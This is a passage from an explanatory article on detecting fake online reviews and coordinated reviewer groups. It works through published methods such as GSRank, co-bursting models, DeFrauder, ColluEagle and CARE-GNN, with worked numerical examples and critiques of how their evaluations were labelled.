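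Their explanation is that the spammers on Yelp, unlike the commissioned writers, knew the businesses and had a real interest in sounding convincing. To test this, they measured how far the vocabulary of fake reviews differs from that of genuine ones. If F(w) and N(w) are the frequencies of a word w in fake and non-fake reviews, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of F(w) log₂(F(w)/N(w)) over all words. It is zero if the frequencies are identical, and its value depends on which set comes first. A symmetrical version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.27 for the commissioned reviews, but only 0.12 for Yelp hotels and 0.10 for Yelp restaurants. Yelp's filtered reviews used mostly the same words as the unfiltered ones, so a word-based classifier had fewer differences to detect.

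Mukherjee and colleagues also concluded that the Yelp spammers had tried too hard to sound genuine, because a few words such as "us", "price", "stay" and "nice" were far more frequent in the filtered reviews. Their figures are hard to believe. In their data, "stay" appears roughly 2,800 times per million words in filtered hotel reviews and about six times per million in the others, which would mean that ordinary guests almost never used the word. The divergence figures were calculated from the same word frequencies, so the failed transfer from commissioned fakes to Yelp is the more reliable result.

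### Are the filtered reviews really fake?

The obvious objection is that the labels come from Yelp's filter. If the filter picks out accounts that behave oddly, a classifier that looks at behaviour will agree with it even when the reviews are honest. This also undermines the text result. If many filtered reviews came from real customers who rarely use Yelp, a classifier trained to spot invented hotel stays should fail to flag them.

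Mukherjee and colleagues anticipated some of this. They used only behaviour that filtering could not change afterwards, which ruled out friend counts, helpfulness votes and the share of an account's earlier reviews that Yelp had filtered. They argued that genuine reviewers are unlikely to behave this way, and that all five features were significantly more common among reviewers whose reviews were filtered. They also pointed out that a review's text alone predicts better than chance whether Yelp filters it, and that Yelp was unlikely to have kept an ineffective filter for years. They conceded that none of this is hard evidence. The statistical link between behaviour and filtering is the weakest of these arguments, because a filter that simply removed reviews for unusual behaviour would produce the same link.

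Later evidence strengthens the objection. In its trust and safety report for 2025, Yelp confirmed that its software weighs hundreds of signals, including user activity. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) compared 707,658 reviews that Yelp recommended with 178,747 that it did not. Reviews by people with few friends and few earlier reviews were less likely to be recommended, even after the researchers allowed for length, spelling, sentiment and a text-based estimate of whether each review was fake.

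A "not recommended" label on Yelp today does not mean that a review is fake. Singhal and colleagues note that Yelp lists reviews that broke its rules, including fakes, in a separate section. Of about 22 million reviews posted in 2025, Yelp's software marked 17% as not recommended, and its staff removed another 11%. The software also gives this label to reviews with too little information about the customer's experience. Yelp may have used different criteria in 2013, but a researcher who treated today's "not recommended" reviews as fakes would mislabel many honest ones.

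Evidence from Amazon is a better reply because it doesn't depend on Yelp's labels. Savage and colleagues flagged accounts by their ratings alone, and those accounts also repeated text and posted in batches. In the Amazon study by Mukherjee and colleagues, a text classifier could tell the reviews of the most suspicious 5% of accounts from those of the least suspicious 5% with 77% accuracy, although the ranking had not used those text features. The classifier could have been picking up individual writing styles, but its accuracy was only 57% when they split the most suspicious accounts into two random groups and tested whether it could tell those apart. So suspicious habits tend to occur together, and the accounts that show them word their reviews differently. Behavioural signals therefore probably detect something real, but these results don't establish how many of the accounts are fraudulent.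 The 83% from Yelp is best read as a rate of agreement with Yelp's filter.

### New, stolen and paid accounts

Most of these signals are uninformative for an account with only one review, the most common kind in Jindal and Liu's Amazon data. Its share of extreme ratings can only be 0% or 100%, and without a second review there is nothing to compare the first with and no gap between reviews to measure. Fazzolari and colleagues describe a workaround by Wang and colleagues, who find older reviews with similar wording and assume that the new reviewer behaves like the people who wrote them. This has the same weakness as judging reviews by their text, since a fake that reads like honest reviews will probably be credited with the good record of honest reviewers.

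A platform can also distrust newcomers by default, as Yelp seems to do to some extent, but then it discounts honest first-time reviewers too. One Yelp user, whom Singhal and colleagues quote from earlier research, explained that a few friends and a few more reviews are enough to get past the filter, and a patient spammer can acquire both.

Buying or hijacking an established account is quicker. Suppose a thief takes over the account of a genuine reviewer with 40 ratings, four of which disagree with the majority, and adds five fake ones that all disagree. The account now has nine disagreements out of 45. With φ at 10% as before, an honest account has about a 3% chance of reaching that number, which is far higher than 1 in 40 million. The account's age and average pace also still look normal. A platform could score recent activity separately, though five reviews are too few for the binomial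 test even when all of them disagree. Private data may work better. Mukherjee and colleagues list internet addresses, locations, session logs and mouse movements among the signals that Yelp could use and outsiders cannot see, and a sudden change in these might reveal a new owner.

Genuine customers who accept money or a discount for a good review are the hardest to detect. Proof of purchase doesn't help because they bought what they reviewed. Their accounts are ordinary, and their five stars may match everyone else's ratings. Their reviews may even be true, but readers don't know about the payment. The evidence is usually in the offer, so Yelp's staff monitor and infiltrate online groups where people trade reviews. In 2025 they identified more than 1,100 groups, posts or individuals trying to trade or pay for reviews, and Yelp placed warnings on 128 business pages after receiving evidence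 that someone had offered payment or other incentives. Many of the offers were on other companies' sites, such as Facebook, Reddit and Craigslist, so a filter that examines only the reviewer's Yelp account would miss them.

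## Finding groups of reviewers who work together

An account that posts three five-star reviews in one week and never posts again could belong to a family just back from a holiday. Three such accounts are more suspicious if they all reviewed the same products. Suppose a site lists 1,000 equally popular products and two honest customers each review three of them. The chance that they pick the same three is about 1 in 166 million. A group can divide its reviews so that no member posts often enough to stand out, but each additional product its members have in common makes coincidence less likely.

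### Mining for shared products

The best-known way to search for such overlaps comes from the 2012 paper on reviewer groups by Mukherjee and colleagues. It uses frequent itemset mining, which retailers use to find goods that shoppers often buy together. Retailers treat each basket as a transaction and the goods in it as items, while Mukherjee and colleagues treated each product as a transaction and the accounts that had reviewed it as items. Any set of two or more accounts that all reviewed the same three or more products becomes a candidate group. They set the minimum at three because smaller overlaps are very likely to be chance, and because the number of sets to search grows exponentially as the minimum falls.

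The data consisted of 109,518 Amazon reviews of 39,392 manufactured products by 53,469 accounts. The search produced 7,052 candidate groups, the largest with 11 members. Many of these groups are innocent, since plenty of people buy and review an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad.

The invented example below has six reviewers and five attractions. Each cell gives the reviewer's star rating and how many days after the attraction's first review it was posted.

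| Reviewer | Jeep tour | Quad-bike tour | Cooking class | Boat trip | Castle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 (day 0) | 5 (day 0) | 5 (day 0) | – | – |
| Ben | 5 (day 1) | 5 (day 2) | 5 (day 0) | – | – |
| Cal | 5 (day 3) | 5 (day 2) | 5 (day 4) | – | – |
| Dee | – | – | 3 (day 100) | 5 (day 200) | 4 (day 300) |
| Eli | – | – | 3 (day 190) | 4 (day 330) | 5 (day 420) |
| Fay | 2 (day 40) | 3 (day 60) | – | 4 (day 0) | 4 (day 0) |

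Ana, Ben and Cal have three attractions in common, and Dee and Eli share a different set of three. Fay shares no more than two with anyone and drops out. Itemset mining also returns every pair within the trio, because any two of them share the same three attractions. Gupta, Aggarwal and Chakraborty (2020), in *Detecting and Characterizing Extremist Reviewer Groups in Online Product Reviews*, discarded any group contained in a larger one. That leaves two candidate groups here. Ana, Ben and Cal are spammers, while Dee and Eli are residents who gradually visited the local sights.

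### Scoring the candidates

Mukherjee and colleagues score each candidate on eight indicators. In the formulas below, F and L are the dates of the group's first and last reviews of a product, and A is the date of anyone's first review of it. The two time limits, about 87 and 270 days, are estimates from 431 groups that human judges had labelled. The example contains no review texts, so the two wording indicators are blank.

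| Indicator | Formula | Ana, Ben, Cal | Dee, Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | 1 − (L − F)/87, or 0 beyond 87 days; highest value for any shared product | 0.98 | 0 |
| Rating deviation | Gap between the group's average rating and everyone else's, divided by 4; highest value | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Early posting | 1 − (L − A)/270, or 0 beyond 270 days; highest value | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Similarity between members | Average cosine similarity of the members' reviews of one product; highest value | – | – |
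| Self-copying | Average cosine similarity of a member's reviews of different products, averaged over members | – | – |
| Size ratio | Members divided by all reviewers of the product, averaged over products | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Group size | Members divided by the size of the largest candidate group | 1 | 0.67 |
| Shared products | Shared products divided by the most that any candidate group shares | 1 | 1 |

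The trio posted closest together on the quad-bike tour, where two days separate the first review from the last, so the time window is 1 − 2/87 = 0.98. Dee and Eli never reviewed the same place less than 90 days apart. Their rating deviation of 0.50 comes from the cooking class, which they gave three stars after the spammers had all given it five. The last three indicators are high for both groups mainly because the example is small. A real castle would have thousands of reviewers, and two of them would be a tiny share.

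Taking the highest value across products means that one suspicious product is enough to give a group a high score. Mukherjee and colleagues chose this deliberately to capture a group's worst behaviour, but it also gives honest people who share many products more chances to score highly by coincidence. A couple who reviewed the castle on the same evening would get a time-window score of 1, however far apart their other reviews were. The deviation score can also exceed its intended maximum of 1. If nobody outside the group has reviewed a product, the formula sets the others' average to zero, so a group of five-star reviewers gets 1.25.

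### How GSRank combines groups, members and products

GSRank, the ranking method in the same paper, also uses the connections between groups, whereas adding up the indicators would judge each group separately. If one group turns out to be spam, other groups with the same members become more suspicious, and so do the products it reviewed.

GSRank first calculates three sets of weights. The weight between a group and a product is the average of five indicators for that product: time window, deviation, early posting, similarity between members and size ratio. The weight between a member and a product is the average of the member's rating deviation, early posting and repeated text for that product. The weight between a group and a member is higher if the member posts at about the same time as the others, if the group is small and if its members have many products in common.

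Scores then pass along these weights. If w(p, g) is the weight between product p and group g, and s stands for a score, then

s(p) = Σ w(p, g) s(g), summed over groups, and s(g) = Σ w(p, g) s(p), summed over products.

The other two sets of weights work in the same way. Every group starts with a score of 0.5. In each round, the scores pass from groups to products, from products to members and from members back to groups, then follow the same route in reverse. GSRank rescales the group scores to add up to 1 and repeats the process until every score changes by less than 0.001, which took 96 rounds on the Amazon data. This procedure, known as power iteration, converges on the dominant eigenvector of a matrix that combines all the weights, so the final scores don't depend on the starting value of 0.5.

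The effect appears in the example even when the calculation uses only groups and products, without similarity in wording. The trio's weights are 0.69 for the jeep tour, 0.64 for the quad-bike tour and 0.61 for the cooking class. Dee and Eli's are 0.24 for the cooking class and 0.16 each for the boat trip and the castle. After one round, the trio has 85% of the total score and the pair has 15%. These shares settle at 89% and 11%.

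Dee and Eli's score stays at 11% only because they reviewed the cooking class, which the trio had made suspicious. Without that link, their score would shrink to zero. The score of a second spammer group would also shrink towards zero if no chain of shared members or products connected that group to the strongest one. Most groups on a large site probably have such a connection, but a low GSRank score is weak evidence of innocence for an isolated group.

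### What the judges found

To test the ranking, Mukherjee and colleagues asked eight employees of Rediff and eBay India to label candidate groups as spam, non-spam or borderline. The judges worked separately for about eight weeks and labelled 2,431 of the 7,052 groups. Each group's score was the average of their verdicts, with one point for spam and half a point for borderline. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high given that people can barely recognise single fake reviews, and the judges said that a group gave them a context for comparison.

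With a cut-off of 0.5, 38% of the labelled groups counted as spam. The table shows how well different kinds of evidence separated the spam groups from the rest. The first four rows are for RankBoost, the most accurate of the seven conventional learning methods tested.

| Evidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the members' reviews | 0.72 |
| Members' individual behaviour | 0.74 |
| The eight group indicators | 0.85 |
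| All three together | 0.86 |
| GSRank | 0.93 |

The first three rows are the best evidence that a group can be detected even when its members can't be detected individually. Averaging the members' individual habits loses most of the information about how those habits coincide. GSRank did better still, and reached 0.95 with a stricter cut-off of 0.7. Among the group indicators, similarity between members' reviews separated spam from non-spam most clearly, followed by the number of shared products and early posting.

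As in the study of single accounts, the judges had seen a list of warning signs similar to some of the indicators, which may make GSRank look more accurate than it is. The test also covered only candidate groups. An account needs at least three reviews to belong to one, and accounts in this collection had written about two on average. A ring that shared only two products would be left out of the test and not counted as a miss.

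### When honest customers overlap

Reviewing the same products is much weaker evidence of coordination when there are few products to choose from. Suppose 10,000 visitors to a resort each review three of its ten attractions at random. Any two of them have a 1 in 120 chance of picking the same three. There are about 50 million pairs of visitors, so roughly 417,000 innocent pairs would become candidates.

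*Enhancing fairness of trading environment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that recommendation systems on shopping sites have a similar effect, because they lead honest customers to review the same products as spammers. Its detector deletes links between accounts whose products and ratings do not agree closely enough, and lets one account belong to several groups. *CABAL* (2026) reports a related problem in a simulation of academic peer review. Three detectors of dense groups each found only about two of 18 colluding reviewers, and honest shared interests had already created much of the grouping.

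Requiring more overlap between accounts' reviews removes many coincidental groups. Gupta and colleagues searched Amazon India for accounts that had reviewed the same brands, and found 5,568 candidate groups with at least ten brands in common, 3,746 with at least 15 and 2,817 with at least 20. They used the 15-brand minimum. But a high minimum leaves only the most prolific reviewers. The 366 accounts in their labelled data had written 45,892 reviews, about 125 each. They labelled 923 groups of these accounts as "extremist" or "moderate" about the brands, and stressed that extremist reviewers may not be fake. Many had verified purchases, although a reviewer can get that mark by buying the product and receiving a cash refund outside Amazon.

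In *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (2016), Li, Fei and colleagues object that people who review the same places are not necessarily spamming together. They add that itemset mining misses loosely connected rings because it requires every member to have reviewed all the shared products. If Cal had skipped the cooking class, the trio would share only two attractions, and only Ana and Ben would remain as a candidate group. A spammer who manages many accounts can create such a loose ring by using a different selection of them to review each product.

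### Accounts that become active together

Li and colleagues grouped reviewers by shared bursts of activity instead of shared products. Their data covered 2.76 million reviews of 4,374 Shanghai restaurants, posted by 633,381 accounts on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Dianping supplied the labels from its own filter. Its chief technology officer put the filter's accuracy at about 95%, and reviewers rarely complained about removals, but the labels are still the company's own judgments about its users.

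The distribution of gaps between consecutive reviews by the same account had two peaks, at about 12 minutes and about 24 days. Li and colleagues therefore assumed that a reviewer switches between a fast state and a slow state. They inferred these states, which can't be observed, with a hidden Markov model. In each state, a gap of length t has a probability density of (1/m)e^(−t/m), where m is the average gap in that state. The model also includes the probabilities of staying in a state or switching after each review.

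With average gaps of 12 minutes in the fast state and 24 days in the slow one, a ten-minute gap is about 1,250 times as probable in the fast state. A gap of about 96 minutes is equally probable in both, and longer gaps point to the slow state. The switching probabilities take account of neighbouring gaps, so a two-hour pause during a busy evening may still count as fast. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states for each account without trying every combination.

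Li and colleagues also fitted separate versions of the model to spammers and to everyone else, which let them classify single accounts from their timestamps alone. This helps with "raised" accounts, which spammers use normally to build a good reputation before posting fake reviews from them. Businesses pay about four times as much for a review from one of these accounts. More than 40% of the spammers in the Dianping data were of this kind, and the model detected 85% of them. That figure leaves out any raised accounts that had fooled Dianping's filter.

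To find groups, Li and colleagues counted how often two accounts reviewed the same restaurant less than three days apart while both were in the fast state. They call this co-bursting. These counts link the accounts into a network, which standard clustering algorithms can divide into groups. Dee and Eli would not be linked, because they never reviewed the same place less than three days apart.

The researchers compared the co-bursting network with one based on shared restaurants by running three clustering algorithms on each. They measured purity, the share of accounts whose label matches the majority label in their cluster. A cluster of eight spammers and two honest customers, for example, has a purity of 80%. Purity was 69% to 72% for the shared-restaurant network and 83% to 88% for the co-bursting network.

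This is a clear improvement, but purity shows only that spammers were clustered with other spammers, and nobody knew which of them had worked together. Purity also cannot fall below the larger class's share of the accounts, so some of the gain may have come from a different mix of accounts in the co-bursting network.

Timing helps separate coordinated reviewers from people who happen to review the same places. Two restaurants 100 metres apart had 3,196 and 8,686 reviewers, and a search for shared reviewers alone would have returned 1,166 people, most of whom may simply have eaten in the neighbourhood. During a two-month spike in 2013, 139 accounts posted fake reviews of both restaurants. Li and colleagues suggest that a spam business can easily sign up a restaurant whose rival is already a customer.

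But honest customers also post in bursts, because people often write up a whole holiday in one evening. Suppose the 10,000 visitors to the resort arrive evenly over a year. If the dates of each person's three reviews were independent, only about two of the 417,000 innocent pairs would match to within three days on all three attractions. If every visitor wrote all three reviews in one evening, about 7,000 pairs would match, and most would probably also be in the fast state. Co-bursting is therefore likely to work less well for tours and hotels than for restaurants with a local clientele.

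### DeFrauder

*Spotting Collective Behaviour of Online Frauds in Customer Reviews* (Dhawan, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeFrauder, which looks for accounts that gave the same products the same ratings at about the same time. It starts with a graph in which each node is a product with a particular rating, such as five stars for the jeep tour. A link between two nodes lists the accounts that gave both ratings within 20 days.

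In the example, the link between five stars for the jeep tour and five stars for the quad-bike tour lists Ana, Ben and Cal. Dee and Eli gave the same number of stars only to the cooking class, so no link lists them both. DeFrauder then turns every link into a node and connects nodes that share a product and rating. This second graph shows which accounts agree on three products. DeFrauder repeats this until no links remain, merging sets of accounts as it goes if their lists of reviewed products are similar enough.

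DeFrauder keeps the groups that average more than 0.4 on six indicators. Three of these measure how much the members' lists of products overlap. The other three measure how closely their ratings agree, how close together their review dates are, and what share of a product's reviewers they make up. DeFrauder lowers the scores of small groups by multiplying every indicator except the share of reviewers by 1/(1 + e^−(r + p − 3)), where r is the number of accounts and p the number of products. This factor is 0.5 for two accounts and one product, and 0.95 for three accounts and three products.

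DeFrauder next ranks the groups. For each product that two accounts both reviewed, it calculates a collusion score, which is zero if they posted more than 20 days apart or gave different numbers of stars. Otherwise, closeness in time contributes 30% of the score, closeness in rating 30%, and similarity of wording 40%. Ana and Cal reviewed the jeep tour three days apart and both gave it five stars. If the cosine similarity of their texts was 0.2, their score would be 0.3 × (1 − 3/20) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.635, before an adjustment that gives more weight to products with few reviews.

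DeFrauder combines these scores into a network of accounts. It then uses the node2vec method to give each account a position in an abstract space, where strongly linked accounts tend to lie close together. DeFrauder rates a group by how tightly its members cluster around their common centre.

Dhawan and colleagues tested the rankings on four collections. The labels for the two Yelp collections come from the site's filter and share its weaknesses, while three people labelled the spammers in the other two. All the methods ranked the same groups, which DeFrauder had found. The results below are for the top 50 groups, measured by NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the groups with the largest share of spammers come first.

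| Collection | Reviews | Accounts | DeFrauder | GSRank | Better of two other graph methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, New York City | 359,052 | 160,225 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Yelp, wider area | 608,598 | 260,227 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Amazon musical instruments | 10,261 | 1,429 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Google Play apps | 325,424 | 321,436 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

DeFrauder came first on three collections, but its lead in New York was small, and GSRank clearly beat it on the larger Yelp set. No other method was consistently second. Dhawan and colleagues also report that DeFrauder finds better groups in the first place, but their evidence is that the groups are larger and the reviews within them more alike. Size is a poor test because a detector that lumped honest customers together would also produce large groups.

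### Staggered campaigns and new products

Spammers can adapt to these methods by posting further apart. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes groups that organise through private messaging channels, review the same products at different times to avoid burst detection, and sometimes pair negative text with a high rating. If Ana, Ben and Cal had reviewed each attraction 30 days apart, they would have had no co-bursts, and their collusion scores in DeFrauder would be zero. Itemset mining would still return them as a candidate group because it ignores dates, but their time-window score would fall from 0.98 to 0.31. The delay would also make the fake reviews less effective, since the third would arrive two months after the first and have less influence on early buyers.

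Choosing a time limit is difficult even when reviewers don't deliberately stagger their reviews. Hussain et al. (2021), in *Spammer group detection and diversification of customers’ reviews*, linked accounts that reviewed a product within a set number of days and gave it similar ratings. They chose two days because a one-day limit found hardly any similar accounts, while a longer limit brought in people who were probably genuine customers with only one or two reviews. Dhawan and colleagues got their best results with 20 days on different data, so a developer cannot safely copy either number to another site.

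The 2026 detector by Zhang and colleagues does not depend on a single time limit. It scores how varied each account's connections are and how repetitive the surrounding pattern is, then passes these scores through a neural network that also takes in dates. Its accuracy was 89.8% on Amazon and 88.3% on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site, where the "reviewers" were people who had liked or commented on videos. The results for Amazon products with different numbers of reviews are more informative:

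| Reviews of the product | Accuracy | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 74.5% | 71.7% | 0.84 |
| 50 to 200 | 81.7% | 78.6% | 0.89 |
| More than 200 | 89.8% | 86.4% | 0.95 |

The headline result for Amazon is identical on every measure to the result for products with more than 200 reviews, so it probably overstates performance on a typical listing. Zhang and colleagues also removed every account and product with fewer than three reviews, so even their weakest figures exclude the hardest cases.

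### The least a group detector needs

All these methods need enough reviews to reveal a connection between accounts. The table gives the smallest case that each can score.

| Method | Accounts | Shared targets | Time between reviews | Reviews per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itemset mining and GSRank | 2 | 3 products | No limit, but the time score is 0 beyond about 87 days | 3 |
| Co-bursting | 2 | 1 restaurant | Less than 3 days | 2, to give a gap to measure |
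| DeFrauder | 2 | 1 product | Up to 20 days for a collusion score | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | 3, and 3 per product |

DeFrauder's minimum looks the most useful against someone who opens new accounts for one campaign and then abandons them, but its indicators cannot separate such accounts from those of honest newcomers. Suppose a new jeep tour has 12 reviewers. Ten of them have never reviewed anything else, and all ten give it five stars over a few weeks, with a standard deviation of ten days in their posting dates. Their product lists are identical because each contains only the tour. They would average about 0.92 on DeFrauder's six indicators, far above the cut-off of 0.4, whether they were ten happy customers or one person with ten accounts.

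Differences in wording might lower a group's collusion score, but fake reviewers can use a language model to vary their wording. Reviewers' IP addresses would be better evidence, but outside researchers and planning agents can't see them.

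## Scoring the whole review network, and how spammers hide in it

GSRank passes suspicion only between candidate groups, their members and their products, so it never scores an account that shares fewer than three products with anyone. Other methods use the whole review graph, which links reviewers to the products they reviewed. They start with a rough guess about every account, then adjust each guess based on the surrounding accounts.

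### Belief propagation

The standard way to make these adjustments is belief propagation, which repeatedly updates the estimate of whether each account is a spammer using the estimates for its neighbours. An early version, FraudEagle, passed estimates between reviewers and products using only the links between them, marked positive or negative. Its successor, SpEagle, added a node for every review and starting scores based on signals such as rating deviation. Neither compares when two accounts reviewed the same product. *ColluEagle* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2019) adds this comparison, using a network that links reviewers directly to one another.

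For each product that two accounts both reviewed, ColluEagle calculates

similarity = 4 × Φ(−d/90) × Φ(−s/3),

where d is the number of days between the reviews, s is the difference in stars, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two five-star reviews on the same day score 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The strength of a link is the highest similarity for any product the two accounts share, and ColluEagle drops links below a threshold, which was 0.6 in one of the main tests. At that setting, a link survives if the accounts gave a product the same number of stars within 47 days, or ratings one star apart within 21 days.

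In the example from the previous section, Ana, Ben and Cal gave five stars to the same three attractions within a few days. Their links to each other have strengths between 0.98 and 1. The link between Dee and Eli has a strength of only 0.32, so ColluEagle drops it. We can add Gus, an honest customer who gave the jeep tour five stars on day 20 and has reviewed nothing else. His links to Ana, Ben and Cal have strengths of 0.82, 0.83 and 0.85.

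Each account also needs a prior, the suspicion it starts with. ColluEagle looks for tight clusters of strongly linked accounts that reviewed mostly the same products, and gives every member of a cluster the same prior. Ana, Ben and Cal each get 0.73. Gus shares only one of their three attractions, so he isn't in a cluster. This example gives accounts like his a prior of 0.2, which Wang and colleagues mention as a possible fixed value.

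In the first round, an account with prior p sends a message along a link of strength c. The message consists of two numbers, one for each label the neighbour could have:

- spammer: p × e^c + (1 − p) × e^(−c)
- genuine: (1 − p) × e^c + p × e^(−c)

The factor e^c is larger than e^(−c), so a probable spammer makes its neighbours look more like spammers, and the effect grows with the strength of the link. Ana's message to Gus is 1.78 for "spammer" and 0.94 for "genuine", or 0.656 and 0.344 after rescaling to sum to 1. Ben's and Cal's rescaled messages are 0.657 and 0.659 for "spammer".

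To get Gus's score, ColluEagle multiplies his prior by all the messages he receives. That gives 0.2 × 0.656 × 0.657 × 0.659 = 0.0568 for "spammer" and 0.8 × 0.344 × 0.343 × 0.341 = 0.0322 for "genuine". His score is 0.0568/(0.0568 + 0.0322) = 0.64.

| Reviewer | Prior | Messages received, for "spammer" | Score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.73 | 0.675 from Ben, 0.673 from Cal, 0.297 from Gus | 0.83 |
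| Gus | 0.20 | 0.656 from Ana, 0.657 from Ben, 0.659 from Cal | 0.64 |

In later rounds, each sender also multiplies in the messages it has received from everyone except the recipient, so that nobody's suspicion comes straight back to them. The rounds continue until the messages stop changing, when the three spammers score above 0.99 and Gus about 0.97. Suspicion can still travel in a circle, from Ana to Ben to Cal and back to Ana, and reinforce itself each time, so the final scores are more useful for ranking accounts than as probabilities. Gus scores so highly because all his neighbours are spammers. On a busier page, he would also have links to other satisfied customers, whose messages would lower his score.

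Wang and colleagues tested ColluEagle on the two Yelp collections used for DeFrauder. They counted a reviewer as a spammer if Yelp had filtered any of their reviews. ColluEagle ranked reviewers better than both earlier methods, by about 20% over SpEagle for the top 1,000 accounts in the larger collection. This result measures agreement with Yelp's filter, so it has all the weaknesses of those labels. The three methods had largely different accounts in their top 2,000, and changing ColluEagle's own thresholds replaced 13% to 41% of its list. Wang and colleagues suggest running several methods to catch more spammers, which is sensible as long as each list is accurate.

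### Products that bought reviews

Few studies of review networks have labels that don't depend on a site's filter or human guesses. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, got theirs by watching sellers buy reviews. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants visited private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for reviewers. The groups averaged about 16,000 members. A reviewer would buy the product and post a five-star review, and the seller would then refund the price through PayPal, sometimes adding a commission.

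The assistants picked a random sample of the products on offer, about 1,500 in all. For comparison, the researchers added 2,714 competitors that appeared in the same search results. They then built a network of products, with a link between any two that had a reviewer in common, and calculated four features for each product:

- Degree is the number of reviewers it shares with other products.
- Eigenvector centrality is high if it shares reviewers with products that themselves share many reviewers.
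- PageRank is similar, but a neighbour with many links counts for less.
- The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that also have reviewers in common. A product with four neighbours has six such pairs, so if three of them share reviewers, the coefficient is 0.5.

The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. They did the same with metadata (such as ratings, review dates and helpfulness votes), the review text, and the photographs.

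| Features | AUROC | Review buyers caught | Competitors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.89 | 80% | 16% |
| Clustering and eigenvector centrality only | 0.88 | 79% | 17% |
| Metadata | 0.87 | 75% | 14% |
| Words | 0.86 | 56% | 7% |
| Photographs | 0.59 | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 0.93 | 83% | 12% |

The network features perform best, but their lead over metadata is so small that it hardly matters. It is more impressive that they do as well as a long list of other evidence with only two numbers per product. But false alarms are a problem. If 100 of 1,000 products had bought reviews, the network classifier would catch 80 of them and raise apparent false alarms on about 145 others. Some of those 145 might have bought reviews too, since nobody checked that the competitors had never bought reviews elsewhere.

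The main argument for network features is that they are hard to fake. A seller can ask for varied wording and space out the dates, but sellers who buy reviews have to share a pool of paid reviewers much smaller than the millions of customers that honest products draw from. To avoid sharing, a seller would need reviewers who hadn't worked for anyone else, and the groups exist because such people are hard to find.

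He and colleagues also tried to find buyers without labels, using all 65,000 products in Amazon's home and kitchen category. They sorted the products into 20 clusters by network features and metadata. Two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. But the researchers had identified the suspects with their already trained classifier, which relies heavily on the same network features, so some agreement was inevitable. The approach also needs time to work. Zhang and colleagues point out that sellers launch thousands of products on Amazon every day, and a new product has few reviewers to share.

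### How spammers blend in

Spammers who know about these methods can add camouflage, ordinary-looking activity that hides an account among genuine users. *FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists four forms: reviewing random products, reviewing popular ones, hijacking honest accounts, and tricking genuine users into reviewing the products the spammers are paid to promote. Rings can also rotate their accounts. One campaign on the Chinese site Weibo used three million fake accounts to follow 20 customers, with a different subset following each customer.

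Belief propagation is vulnerable to camouflage reviews because an account's score depends on its neighbours. Suppose Ana reviews the castle on the same day as three honest visitors and gives it the same number of stars. ColluEagle would link each of them to her with strength 1. If their priors are 0.2, their messages would cut her first-round score from 0.83 to 0.20. Her prior would also fall, because her list of attractions would no longer match Ben's and Cal's. A popular castle may have hundreds of reviews a month, so one camouflage review could be enough.

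A camouflage review costs almost nothing on a site that accepts reviews from anyone. It costs more on Amazon if the spammer wants it marked as a verified purchase, because the spammer has to buy the product and no seller will refund one that isn't part of the deal. However, many people in the Facebook groups are probably ordinary shoppers who already have genuine purchases to review, so camouflage costs them nothing extra.

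Ban and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing products instead of accounts. Suppose 60 fake accounts serve 20 tour companies, and each account reviews ten of them. Any two companies then share about 14 of their 46 combined fake reviewers, a Jaccard similarity of 0.31. If every account also reviews 50 popular sights, the similarity doesn't change, because the tour companies still have the same reviewers. To hide the connection, the ring has to create or buy more accounts. With 120 accounts that review five companies each, the similarity falls to 0.12.

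In one test of FraudTrap's clustering method, Ban and colleagues added 200 invented accounts and 50 products with paid reviews to Amazon reviews of office goods. The method counts only each product's few strongest links. They compared it with ordinary label propagation, which repeatedly gives each product the most common label among its neighbours. Both methods scored perfectly without camouflage. Label propagation's AUROC fell to 0.79 with five camouflage reviews per account, while FraudTrap's was still 0.998 with 20.

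However, genuine reviews weaken the product comparison. If each tour company in the example also had 300 honest reviews, all from different people, the similarity between two companies would drop from 0.31 to 0.02. This kind of detector is therefore better at catching businesses that have bought most of their reviews than established ones that have bought a few.

### Choosing which neighbours to trust

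Graph neural networks have a similar weakness. They start with a list of features for each node, such as a review's length and rating deviation, and repeatedly mix each node's features with the average of its neighbours'. A classifier then scores the result. If a suspicious review has nine ordinary neighbours, the averaging makes it look ordinary too.

CARE-GNN, which Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, designed for this problem, filters the neighbours before it averages them. It treats each type of link separately. On Yelp, where the nodes are reviews, the links join reviews by the same person, reviews that gave a business the same number of stars, and reviews of a business from the same month. For each type of link, CARE-GNN works in four steps:

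1. A small classifier makes a first guess about each node from its features alone.
2. CARE-GNN ranks a node's neighbours by how close their first guesses are to its own.
3. It keeps the top share of them, initially half, and ignores the rest. After each pass through the training data, it raises this share by two percentage points if the neighbours it kept were at least as similar as in the previous pass, and otherwise lowers it by the same amount.
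4. It averages the neighbours that remain, then combines the averages for the different types of link, with more weight for types where it kept a larger share.

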